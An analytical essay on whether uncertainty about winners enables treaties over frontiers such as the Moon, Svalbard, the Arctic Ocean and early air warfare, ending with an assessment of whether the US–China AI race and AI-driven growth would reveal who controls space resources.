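The United States had little to gain from owning the Moon. American researchers had studied lunar mining since the early 1960s, and the US Bureau of Mines worked on drills, conveyor belts and ways to extract water from rock. One of its research directors said that even pure platinum would cost too much to bring back. Sovereignty would also have been a poor way to secure the minerals. *The Province of All Mankind* compares the Moon to Saudi Arabia, where American companies had extracted oil, and Guatemala, where they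 had grown bananas, without the United States annexing either country.

A leader therefore had no strong reason to break the ban, even if it expected the Moon to be valuable one day. It could accept that nobody owned the ground and still oppose any rule that stopped it from owning the ore. The United States did this when it kept the Outer Space Treaty and refused the Moon Agreement. The ban's survival refutes a broad version of the clear-leader claim, in which every agreement fails once somebody leads, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a leader would keep a rule that took away something it wanted.

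### Owning the ore without owning the ground

The Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of celestial bodies by sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, but does not define appropriation or mention mining. In *Interstitial Space Law*, Durkee describes a long-running dispute over whether the ban covers private companies and the resources they remove. One side argues that a country which lets a company own part of the Moon is appropriating it indirectly. The other side compares mining with fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch.

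In 2015 Congress chose the second reading when it passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets American citizens possess, transport, use and sell resources they recover from space. Hasin's *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* notes that the Act interprets the international rules instead of trying to change them, and calls it the first modern claim by a major participant.

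Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In 2020 NASA contracted to buy small amounts of lunar soil from several companies, including the Japanese and Luxembourg branches of ispace. Sandler sees the choice of foreign companies as a signal that ownership of the soil could already pass across borders.

Durkee explains how such steps could let companies help change the law governing their own industry without a new treaty. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so a company's conduct can count as that of its home state. If companies act as though they own what they dig up, and governments do not object, lawyers can cite this as evidence of what the parties take the treaty to mean.

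According to Yan, who draws on Hasin's research, Russia was the only spacefaring state to oppose the American law, and it later said it was interested in mining space resources itself. China said nothing, which Hasin attributes to its possible interest in lunar resources. But Sandler reports that many states still deny that such practice creates binding law.

Governments had saved the treaty before by reading it narrowly. Two days before the signing ceremony in 1967, the Soviet Union successfully tested a weapon designed to carry a nuclear warhead through part of an orbit. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, later said that the weapon did not break the treaty because it never completed a full orbit. Both governments kept the rule but allowed a weapon that many people thought it forbade.

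The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, apply the permissive reading to cooperation on the Moon. They hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, areas around a site where operators coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. Sandler asks whether such zones could become a form of exclusive control. This could matter most for ice near the lunar poles, because a zone around a small deposit might keep competitors away without any formal claim. The Accords had 24 signatories when Rabitz wrote in 2023 and 59 by December 2025, but Russia and China had not signed.

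The new laws and the Accords support a mild form of the revealed-value claim. As mining began to look possible, governments reinterpreted the ban so that it would not block mining. But nobody has yet shown that space mining is worth much. Rabitz reports that the first generation of asteroid-mining companies failed, so governments were acting in the hope of valuable deposits before any had been proved.

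Countries other than the leader also wanted permissive rules. Luxembourg has no rockets, and most signatories of the Accords have no prospect of running their own lunar mines soon, but they may expect to gain as investors, suppliers or partners of the United States. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and left the Moon Agreement in January 2024, while Australia belongs to both. Countries that looked certain to be recipients in 1979 can now hope to earn enough from space that they would have to pay a share to others. This blurs the old division between payers and recipients but has not produced a sharing regime.

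### Whether enough uncertainty remains

Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and in late 2026 it was still unclear which country would return people there first. China aims to land astronauts by 2030, and the United States is trying to do so before China does. Both plan a lasting presence. Landing first would bring prestige and perhaps a good site, but it would not determine who could mine at a profit.

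A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has been discussing rules for space resources since 2021. Its work plan runs until 2027, and it is meant to recommend principles rather than write a binding treaty. Spacefaring states have generally preferred rules that let operators keep what they extract. Russia has said it would at least consider sharing benefits. China supports the talks and stresses the Outer Space Treaty's promise to benefit all countries, though Rabitz doubts it would give up much once its own lunar programme stood to lose from sharing.

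Rabitz concludes that a common-heritage regime for space resources is "highly implausible". He defines such a regime as a binding treaty that includes most spacefaring and other states and has precise rules for sharing. His main reason is that two parties cannot both use the same ore, so whoever mines it would lose by sharing. No state seems to have both the power and the desire to lead the others towards such a treaty. He also sees no obvious package deal like the one that helped negotiators agree on the law of the sea, because spacefaring states want little that the others could offer in return.

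Competition for the same ore is a weaker objection than Rabitz suggests. In the insurance model, sharing is a pure loss only to a state that already knows it will be the miner. Rabitz himself expects agreement to be easier while commercial stakes are small, as they still are. His other two reasons are harder to answer. Even if the United States and China were equally unsure which of them would win, they could insure each other without giving anything to countries that cannot reach the Moon.

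Yan is more hopeful, arguing that a veil of ignorance could help governments write less self-interested rules on property, debris and weapons in space, much as the RAND researchers suggested for asteroids. Nobody knows which deposits will be profitable or which companies will survive. This uncertainty about individual winners may be enough to produce rules that every operator could need, such as how close one mine may come to another. It is less likely to produce a sharing regime, because most governments have a fair idea of whether they will be contributing or receiving.

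Hasin doubts that it is best to settle everything before mining begins. He expects the rules to develop in four stages, from pioneers mining under national laws, through coordination and allocation, to full regulation. On this view, states will agree to more when crowding and conflict give them a reason to, and a comprehensive regime will have to wait until countries without space programmes have enough leverage over those that have them. The law of the sea also developed in stages, which gives his view some support. But states that wait for conflict before they bargain will know much more about who is winning, and by then the pioneers may already hold the best sites.

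## Was it uncertainty about the winner, or only that little was at stake?

While nobody can exploit a frontier, nobody knows who will win it, and it is worth very little to anyone. A state might sign a treaty because it cannot tell who will gain, or because it is giving up almost nothing. In most of the usual examples both were true, so we cannot tell from them which one mattered.

Low stakes could produce the whole pattern even if everyone knew from the start who the winner would be. Suppose a frontier would be worth 1,000 units to the winner, but there is only a 10% chance that exploiting it will ever be possible, and not for thirty years. At a discount rate of 5%, the prospect is worth about 23 units to that state today, and it might well give that up for some goodwill. If engineers then raise the chance to 90% and cut the wait to five years, the prospect is worth about 705 units, and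 the same state has a strong reason to leave the treaty.

The two explanations make different predictions in only two situations. When a frontier is valuable but nobody knows who will win it, the uncertainty explanation predicts agreement and the low-stakes explanation predicts none. When a frontier is nearly worthless but has an obvious winner, the predictions are reversed. Three less familiar agreements help to distinguish between the explanations.

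### Coal on Svalbard

No state owned Svalbard, a group of Arctic islands north of Norway formerly known as Spitsbergen, until the 1920s. In *Mining for Sovereignty*, Arlov (2022) describes a coal rush there between 1900 and 1920. Prospectors and companies from several countries made more than a hundred claims, and there was no authority to settle their disputes. A photograph in the Fram Centre's *Occupation and conflict* shows one man's claim sign from 1913 beside a sign that a Sheffield company put up a year later to contest it.

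Norway, Sweden and Russia drafted a plan to govern the islands jointly, but a wider conference rejected it in 1914. *The Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty* (Jensen, 2020) reports that Germany wanted more influence, Russia opposed this, and the United States disliked the idea of rule by the three northern states. It was unclear who would end up dominating the islands. The largest companies were American and British, while most of the miners were Norwegian. States therefore failed to agree when the eventual winner was in doubt and companies were already digging coal.

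The First World War removed most of that doubt. The main American company closed its mines in 1915, and Norwegian investors bought all its property the next year. Three more Norwegian companies started up, and the price of coal quadrupled. By 1919, when Norway asked the Paris peace conference for sovereignty, its companies dominated mining on the islands. A commission of five powers still settled the terms in about three months, and nine states signed the treaty in February 1920. That would have been unlikely if states agreed only while nobody knew who would gain.

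The Svalbard Treaty gave Norway, the leading contender, "full and absolute sovereignty" over the islands, but with unusual limits. Citizens of all member states may hunt, fish and mine there on the same terms as Norwegians, so the other states kept the access they already had. Norway may tax the islands only to pay for running them, and may not build naval bases or fortifications there. The Norwegian foreign ministry disliked the clauses on foreigners' rights, but its envoy in Paris insisted that Norway would not get sovereignty without them.

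Politics, as well as coal, had changed since 1914. Germany had lost the war and Russia was fighting a civil war, so two of the states that had blocked each other no longer took a full part. The Allies also knew that neutral Norway had lost about half its merchant fleet. These changes probably explain the timing better than anything that happened in the mines. But the case is still a counterexample to the unknown-winner claim, which allows no exceptions.

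The treaty is still in force in its original form, but coal soon became a weak test of it. Prices fell in the early 1920s, and Arlov reports that Norway spent about 20 million kroner keeping the mining companies in business. Norway formally took over the islands in 1925, and running them still costs more than they bring in.

The continental shelf became a harder test when oil companies began asking about it in the 1960s. Norway holds that the equal-access rules stop at the edge of its territorial waters, but Russia, Iceland, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have indicated that they disagree. *A Unique International Problem* describes the question as much debated. In practice, Norway has treated foreign fishing fleets around Svalbard more or less equally since 1977, but it has kept the snow crab on the seabed for its own fishermen. In 2017 it arrested a Latvian trawler that was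 catching crab under a European Union licence. This gives the revealed-value claim some support. No state has left the treaty, but Norway has interpreted it narrowly where something new turned out to be valuable, much as governments did with the ban on owning the Moon.

### Fish under the Arctic ice

Nobody has ever fished commercially in the international waters around the North Pole. Ice made fishing there impossible until recently, according to the preamble to the *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*, in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In this treaty, nine states and the European Union agreed in 2018 to keep their fishing fleets out while scientists studied the area. The ban took effect in 2021 for 16 years, then continues for five years at a time unless a party objects.

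The governments had a fairly good idea of who would do the fishing. Balton, who chaired the talks, writes in *The Arctic Fisheries Agreement Enters into Force* that the five states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean wanted a longer ban, while the European Union and the Asian countries, whose fleets were looking for new waters, wanted a shorter one. They compromised on sixteen years. We would expect a dispute over duration if each government already knew which side it was on.

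Nobody knew whether there were enough fish to catch. The case is therefore fairly close to the corner where the winners are known but the value is low, and the result favours the low-stakes explanation. The fit is imperfect because nobody could say which of the fishing countries would catch the most. The coastal states also wanted the ban to protect fish stocks nearer their shores.

Balton thinks the uncertainty that mattered was about the ecosystem. The governments agreed largely because they didn't know enough to manage a fishery without ruining it. They all shared that risk, so it had little to do with who would win.

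The negotiation was slow even though little was at stake. Congress called for an agreement in 2008, but the Russian government doubted for years that one was needed.

The agreement has held so far, but no government has yet had to turn down a profitable catch. Balton (2026) reports in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working together* that in June 2026 the ban was still in place and Russian experts were still attending meetings, despite the war in Ukraine. The parties were also drafting rules for small exploratory fisheries.

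### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Russia proposed limits on several kinds of new weapon. A committee first voted to permanently ban dropping explosives from balloons, but Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* explains that balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much military use, and that a time limit "preserves liberty of action" in case inventors improved them. The declaration applied only to wars between the states that accepted it (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching...*).

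The proposals that the same delegates rejected are more revealing. One would have banned automatic rifles. No army had yet adopted them, so no country had an obvious head start, but everyone could see that they would be useful. Nine states voted for the ban, six voted against and six abstained, and Russia was the only great power in favour. The delegates also refused to freeze the design of field guns, with only Russia and Bulgaria abstaining. If uncertainty about the winner were enough, the ban on automatic rifles should have done about as well as the one on balloons. The comparison is imperfect because rich countries could probably re-equip their armies faster and may have expected to gain.

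Some delegates treated ignorance about a weapon as a reason not to ban it. When the conference voted to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas, the American naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, opposed the ban partly because nobody had yet built a practical shell of this kind. He thought nobody could judge such a weapon before seeing what it did.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, France and Germany had steerable airships. The conference voted to renew the balloon ban until a third conference met, but most of the great powers would not join. In a note reprinted in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, the lawyers Schindler and Toman say that progress in flying had made the great powers more cautious. The list of parties in Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) includes Britain and the United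 States, but not France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia. German airships bombed London in 1915. The third conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force.

The new airships showed that bombing might work and that France and Germany were ahead, so those two countries' refusals fit either explanation. Italy, Japan and Russia also stayed out, but they had no comparable lead, so their absence fits the low-stakes explanation better. Japan's delegates gave a third reason, which was that they saw little use in binding themselves towards some powers while others remained free.

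### Comparing the cases

The table gives each explanation's prediction and sorts twelve cases by how valuable the frontier looked at the time and how clear it was who would win. A case counts as an agreement if most of the states best placed to exploit the frontier accepted the terms.

| | Winner unknown | Winner known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value low | Both explanations predict agreement. Balloons, 1899: agreement. Outer Space Treaty, 1967: agreement. Antarctic mining ban, 1991: agreement. | Only low stakes predict agreement. Moon Agreement, 1979: failure. Revised seabed rules, 1994: agreement. Central Arctic Ocean, 2018: agreement. |
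| Value high | Only uncertainty predicts agreement. Automatic rifles, 1899: failure. Bombing from the air, 1907: failure. Svalbard, 1914: failure. | Both explanations predict failure. Svalbard, 1920: agreement. Coastal zones, 1982: agreement. Seabed mining rules, 1982: failure. |

States agreed in five of the six cases where the value was low, but in only two of the six where it was high. Knowing the winner made little difference. States agreed in four of the six cases with a known winner and in three of the six with an unknown one, whereas the theory predicts more agreement when the winner is unknown.

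Twelve hand-picked cases are far too few for statistics, and several could be classified differently. Svalbard's coal was valuable to the companies but trivial to the great powers, and before the war it met less than 2% of Norway's demand. If both Svalbard cases move to the low-value row, states agreed in six of eight low-value cases and one of four high-value ones, so the gap between the two rates stays the same. Aviation in 1907 is also hard to classify, because France and Germany had a lead but not a secure one.

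Both agreements over valuable frontiers had obvious winners, who gave the other states something in return. Norway granted equal access to Svalbard, and coastal states accepted free passage for other countries' ships. An obvious winner may even make agreement easier, because the other states know whom to bargain with and what to ask for.

### Explanations without a veil

Harold Demsetz gave economists their standard account of why rules change as a resource becomes valuable. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), he argued that people create property rights when the gains from enclosing a resource outweigh the burden of marking and policing it. His main example was the Montagnais, a hunting people in eastern Canada. Before the fur trade they hunted freely, because one family's hunting did little harm to the others. The trade made beavers much more valuable and overhunting more serious,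 so families divided the land into separate territories.

Demsetz's theory predicts the same breakdown as the veil of uncertainty. While a frontier is worth little, nobody encloses it, and an agreement to leave it open is easy to keep. Once it is worth more than it costs to enclose, somebody will want to enclose it, whether or not people could have guessed who. But Demsetz would expect new rules to replace the old ones, while the revealed-value claim is only that the agreement breaks down.

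Svalbard fits Demsetz's theory quite well. The miners needed someone to register their claims and settle their disputes, and the Norwegian government's *Framework under international law* says that growing economic activity made it necessary to clarify the islands' status. The treaty then required Norway to write a mining code. But the theory does not explain why Norway got the islands, or why it wanted them. Arlov finds that Norway's main motive before the war was national pride and that hopes of profit were small.

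Another possible explanation is that an agreement saves both sides the expense of a contest. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth V, each spends c, and the first wins with probability p. They expect pV − c and (1 − p)V − c, which add up to V − 2c. By agreeing, they save 2c whatever p is, so both can gain even if they know who would win. If each would spend 20 units, together they save 40, which is 40% of a prize of 100 but only 4% of a prize of 1,000. Unless spending on the contest rises with the prize, this alone would make small prizes relatively easier to settle.

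The clear-leader claim also follows from this model without a veil. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 20, a state whose chance of winning is below 20% would expect a net loss from competing. Its rival can then take the prize without a fight, so the rival has no reason to offer anything.

Jensen reports that the Allies saw settling Svalbard's status as one condition for a lasting peace in Europe, which gives this explanation some support. But the explanation does not account for the failure in 1914, when the rivalry was sharper and avoiding a conflict should have been worth more.

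Other scholars emphasise leadership. *Political leadership and regime formation* distinguishes structural leaders, who use their state's power as leverage, from entrepreneurial leaders, who broker deals, and intellectual leaders, who supply ideas. Norway's envoy in Paris, Fredrik Wedel Jarlsberg, was a good example of an entrepreneurial leader. When the commission asked for a draft treaty, he and two lawyers wrote one in three days. American diplomats did similar work for the Arctic fisheries agreement over several years.

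Leadership is not enough, though, since Norway also led the talks that failed in 1914 and Russia led the failed attempt to ban new rifles. Its effect is also hard to test, because we tend to notice leaders after they succeed. Rabitz admits the concept is surprisingly difficult to define.

Linking Svalbard to the wider peace settlement probably mattered too, because it let Norway make its claim when Germany was defeated and the Allies had reason to be generous. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, group theories of regimes by those three factors and consider how to combine them. A combination seems right for Svalbard, since power largely decided who negotiated in 1919 and the terms reflected the interests of the states that wanted to keep mining.

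### Frontiers that never had a treaty

All these comparisons use only cases where governments at least tried to agree, so they leave out frontiers that one country took for itself. In 1856, for example, the US Congress passed the Guano Islands Act, which let American citizens take possession of unclaimed islands covered in bird droppings, then a valuable fertiliser. Lists of frontier agreements include no general treaty on guano islands.

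The omission could hide the true effect of uncertainty or create a false one. Suppose ten frontiers got treaties, and in eight of them nobody knew who would win. If there were 100 frontiers in all and the winner was unknown in 80, states reached agreement in 10% of the uncertain cases (8 of 80) and 10% of the others (2 of 20), so uncertainty made no difference. If the winner was unknown in only 50 of the 100, the rates are 16% (8 of 50) and 4% (2 of 50), and uncertainty looks very helpful. The ten treaties are the same in both examples, so we can't tell from the treaties alone which is right.

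Governments rarely discuss a frontier before someone might be able to use it, as with the Arctic Ocean once its ice began to retreat. Most attempts at agreement therefore come in the short period when exploitation is imaginable but not yet profitable. Uncertainty about who will benefit will be common in that period even if it does nothing to help governments agree.

The definition of a regime also matters. Levy and colleagues separate classic regimes, whose members mostly follow explicit rules, from "dead letter" regimes, which exist mainly on paper. If researchers count only classic regimes, they exclude the Moon Agreement, which the leading states did not join even though little was at stake. Counting every signed text would make treaties that nobody uses look like successes.

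*Polar politics*, a book edited by Young and Osherenko (1993), comes closest to a systematic test. It sets out hypotheses about how regimes form and compares five cases: North Pacific fur seals, Svalbard, polar bears, the ozone layer, and Arctic haze, which is air pollution that drifts north. Using the same hypotheses for all five makes it harder to pick a different explanation for each treaty. The chapter on haze covers the conditions for failure as well as success.

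The fur seal treaty is another case that fits poorly with the claim that agreement depends on not knowing who will benefit. By 1911 everyone knew what the skins were worth and which countries owned the breeding islands. The United States and Russia still signed a treaty with Britain and Japan, giving them a share of the skins in return for an end to hunting at sea.

The five cases differ in too many other ways to show how much uncertainty helps. Only one, Svalbard, was a frontier in the sense of unclaimed territory. Levy and colleagues were preparing a much larger database of international regimes, which would allow tests across many cases. But that database would also leave out frontiers where no regime formed.

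## Would advances in AI show early who will win?

In the cases so far, governments judged who would win a frontier by things they could see, such as coal mines, rockets and mining ships. Advances in AI could show who will win the resources of space before anyone builds a mine there. But governments would first have to know which country leads in AI, whether that lead gives control of space, and what the resources there are worth.

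The contest for space would stay fairly open if people were sure who would win the AI race but unsure whether the winner would also win in space. Suppose everyone gives the United States a 90% chance of having the best AI when it matters, but gives the AI leader only a 60% chance of beating its rival in space. The American chance of winning in space is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. If the AI leader had a 95% chance in space, the American chance would be 86%. In the insurance model, the surplus from a deal would then fall from 97% of the total to 72%.

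### Who leads in AI

American companies have the best models, but their lead over Chinese ones is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time, a level that a publicly available American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

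The measured gap depends heavily on the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, the model was about as good as American models released two months before, but on CAISI's own suite, part of which is not public, it was about eight months behind. It scored 90% on a well-known science test, against 96% for the best American model, but only 44% against 78% on an unpublished programming test. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

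The gap also varies by skill. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government study of hacking ability, and the top American models averaged 76.2%. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks would see a clear American lead, while one looking at general rankings might see a close race.

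Rankings of AI models change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The same article quotes the researcher Samm Sacks calling the American lead "narrow and fragile". In October, Kimi K3's successor scored 55 on a widely used index, behind only one model, which scored 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual survey of AI. Buchanan and Tullock's argument about dominant groups implies that this turnover makes general rules more attractive to whoever is ahead.

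Computing power, by contrast, is concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

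Chinese models have stayed close to American ones even though China has about a seventh of the computing power. One reason may be distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a better one. The US government accuses Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Smuggled chips have also helped. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they provided roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025. Both methods help a follower keep up more than overtake. If American companies stopped releasing their best models or controlled chips better, the gap would probably widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

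Computing power may also matter more once AI does most AI research. A country with seven times as many chips could run seven times as many equally able AI researchers if it used all its chips for that research. The chip figures are therefore better evidence of a lasting American lead than the model rankings, though they cannot show who will use the chips well.

### What a six-month lead means

A lead of a given number of months matters more as progress speeds up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's older estimate, quoted in *METR Time Horizons*, was that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about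 3.6 months for METR's tasks, which are largely software.

If two countries follow the same path and one is L months ahead, the ratio between their time horizons is

2^(L / doubling time)

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a developer with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival's can. If doubling takes seven months, the same lead means tasks only about 1.8 times as long. Kinniment and colleagues give 27 hours as the highest value for public models. If the leader's models can handle tasks of that length, a rival six months behind can handle tasks of about eight and a half hours at the faster pace and about fifteen hours at the slower one.

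| Estimate of the gap | Lag in months | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4, on benchmarks its developer reported | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4, on the government's suite (CAISI) | 8 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
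| Upper estimate for Chinese models (Ahmed) | 9 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

These ratios are only illustrations, because the lags come from tests other than METR's and the Chinese models may be improving at a different pace.

None of these figures is a probability of winning. The ratio of 3.2 to 1 compares the length of the tasks that the leader's and the rival's models can do, and the rival's models will do the same tasks six months later. Who wins depends on whether the leader can use those six months to do something that its rival cannot undo.

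The chance of reaching a decisive capability first also depends on how predictable progress is. Suppose that two countries expect to reach it six months apart. If each date has a standard deviation of 12 months, so that being wrong by a year would be unsurprising, the country that is ahead has a 64% chance of arriving first. With a standard deviation of three months, its chance is 92%. A government that knows the size of the gap may therefore still be quite unsure who will win.

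AI research that speeds itself up could widen the gap between the leader and its rivals. METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at the American company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If only the leader doubles its speed, a gap worth six months of progress at the old rate grows to eighteen months' worth after a year, because the leader makes two years of progress while its rival makes one. If both double their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower matches each of the leader's models in three months instead of six.

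An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's evidence makes full automation of AI research look much closer, but only moderately supports the idea that an explosion will happen. Better models provide more research labour, and that labour has so far doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power holding it back. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later and that an explosion is far from inevitable.

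### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in software gives control of space only if AI can also build things. *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published in 2025, describes three steps by which this might happen. AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and factories full of robots could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

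Forethought's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) argues that a country could use such growth to dominate without conquering anyone. If all countries grew at the same steady rate, their shares of the world economy would stay the same. But automated research and industry may make an economy grow faster as it gets larger, because a bigger economy can run more AI researchers and build more robots.

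Suppose one bloc has an output of 60 and the rest of the world 40, and each one's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its output, starting at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years their outputs are 150 and 67, which gives the larger bloc 69% of the total. Its share reaches 86% after fifteen years and 93% a year later. Most of the increase comes near the end, so a rival that waits for proof of the trend may have very little time to respond.

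The argument assumes that the leader starts with more than half of the relevant resources and does not trade with the others, since trade would let them share in its growth. The United States produces well under half of world output, but it has far more than half of AI computing power, so it already has the required share if chips limit growth. If factories limit growth, China is better placed, because it is the world's largest manufacturer.

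Some writers on the long-term future divide the contest into stages. One country might use AI and self-replicating machines to dominate the Earth's resources, and that would determine the fate of space. If no country did, the next contest would be over the Sun, which holds 99.8% of the solar system's mass. The winner would gain a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Powers would compete for other stars only if several of them remained after that stage.

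A small head start in building a swarm could become large, because the collectors would power the mines and factories that make more collectors. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg sketched a plan to dismantle Mercury for material in about 31 years, with nearly all the mining done in the last few. If a country's first collectors multiplied eightyfold in four years, a rival starting after those four years would have to spend $40 billion to match the first country's $500 million investment.

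But a rival with the same technology would have no reason to wait four years, so the realistic head start is the time it takes to copy or steal that technology. The formula for time horizons also applies to factories. If the number of factories doubles every year, a six-month head start gives the leader only 1.4 times as many as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as many, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times as many. So a lead as short as the present one in AI could decide who controls space only if machines reproduced much faster than Forethought expects robot factories to at first.

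A leader would probably struggle to stay ahead. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best ones, so anyone with enough chips can use similar AI. Spies can steal a model's parameters, and the smuggling estimates show that governments have trouble controlling even large physical goods. A leader would therefore have to protect its designs as well as produce them.

Physical shortages could also slow the leader down. Epoch AI reports that companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing computing power much faster would require dramatic economic changes. Nobody has yet built a space factory that can refine asteroid ore or copy itself. Engineers would have to keep such machines working for years in strong radiation and remove their waste heat without air or water. AI could help with the designs, but someone would still have to build prototypes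 and learn from their failures.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

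METR's tests give them some support. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running an asteroid mine would require many similarly open-ended decisions, although a rocket engine or a drill is fairly easy to test. Models were improving rapidly when these tests were run, so the results are a better guide to the next year or two than to the next twenty years.

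The United States also leads in space launch. In 2024 SpaceX alone made about half of the world's orbital launches and lifted most of the mass, while China made 68 launches. SpaceX now also owns Colossus 2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest AI data centre in the world. Because one American company has a large position in both AI and launch, it is easier to imagine an AI lead turning into a lead in space.

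But most of those launches put communications satellites into Earth orbit, and China could still return people to the Moon first. Launch capacity would also matter less if the first few machines could build the rest in space. A country would then need only enough rockets to deliver those first machines, and China already has enough.

### Would AI show what space is worth?

AI could improve estimates of the value of space well before it built anything there. Telescopes and lunar orbiters have collected far more data than scientists have studied closely, and better software could find promising asteroids or ice deposits in it. AI could also model the cost of a mine, as the MIT team did for seabed nodules in the 1970s, and test thousands of designs instead of a few.

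These estimates would still be limited, because the light an asteroid reflects gives information about its surface but little about how metal is distributed inside. Only a sample can settle that, much as only drilling can prove an oil field in Antarctica. Prices would be even harder to forecast, because a mine that brought back large amounts of platinum would lower the metal's price.

Finding metal on an asteroid would also reveal less about who will gain than finding oil in Antarctica would, because no country has a recognised claim to any part of an asteroid. If everyone learned that an asteroid was rich in metal, and all had equal chances of reaching it, the news would mostly reduce level uncertainty. In the insurance model, that would not weaken the case for a deal.

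Knowing the value would do more harm to a deal if one country had already pulled ahead in space technology, because that country would learn from the same survey how much it would lose by sharing. So a survey's effect on bargaining depends largely on whether it comes before or after the other two questions are settled.

AI may change the value of space as well as measure it. There is now little demand for metal or sunlight from beyond the Earth's orbit. An economy whose factories doubled every year would soon need much more of both and would run into limits on land, energy and waste heat on Earth. The growth that provides the first good evidence that space is extremely valuable might therefore also show which country can reach it.

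Governments might not believe the same forecasts in any case, as the recent seabed talks showed. If American and Chinese officials each relied on their own country's AI, better forecasts could make them disagree more.

### Secrecy could hide the leader

Advances in AI could also make the winner harder to predict, because the most important progress happens inside companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, but a foreign government could not check most of the reasoning behind them. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of it.

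Secrecy does not necessarily preserve a useful veil of uncertainty. The insurance model works only if both sides face the same odds, but under secrecy each side knows its own position and has to guess at the other's. A government that knows it is far ahead will refuse an equal split, so a government's willingness to accept one suggests that it is not far ahead.

How much that suggestion matters depends on how strongly the parties dislike risk. With logarithmic utility, even a power with a 90% chance of winning would accept half, so accepting reveals little about its chances. A risk-neutral power would accept half only if it thought it was more likely to lose. If it accepted, its rival could infer this and hold out for more, so the acceptance itself might cause the deal to collapse.

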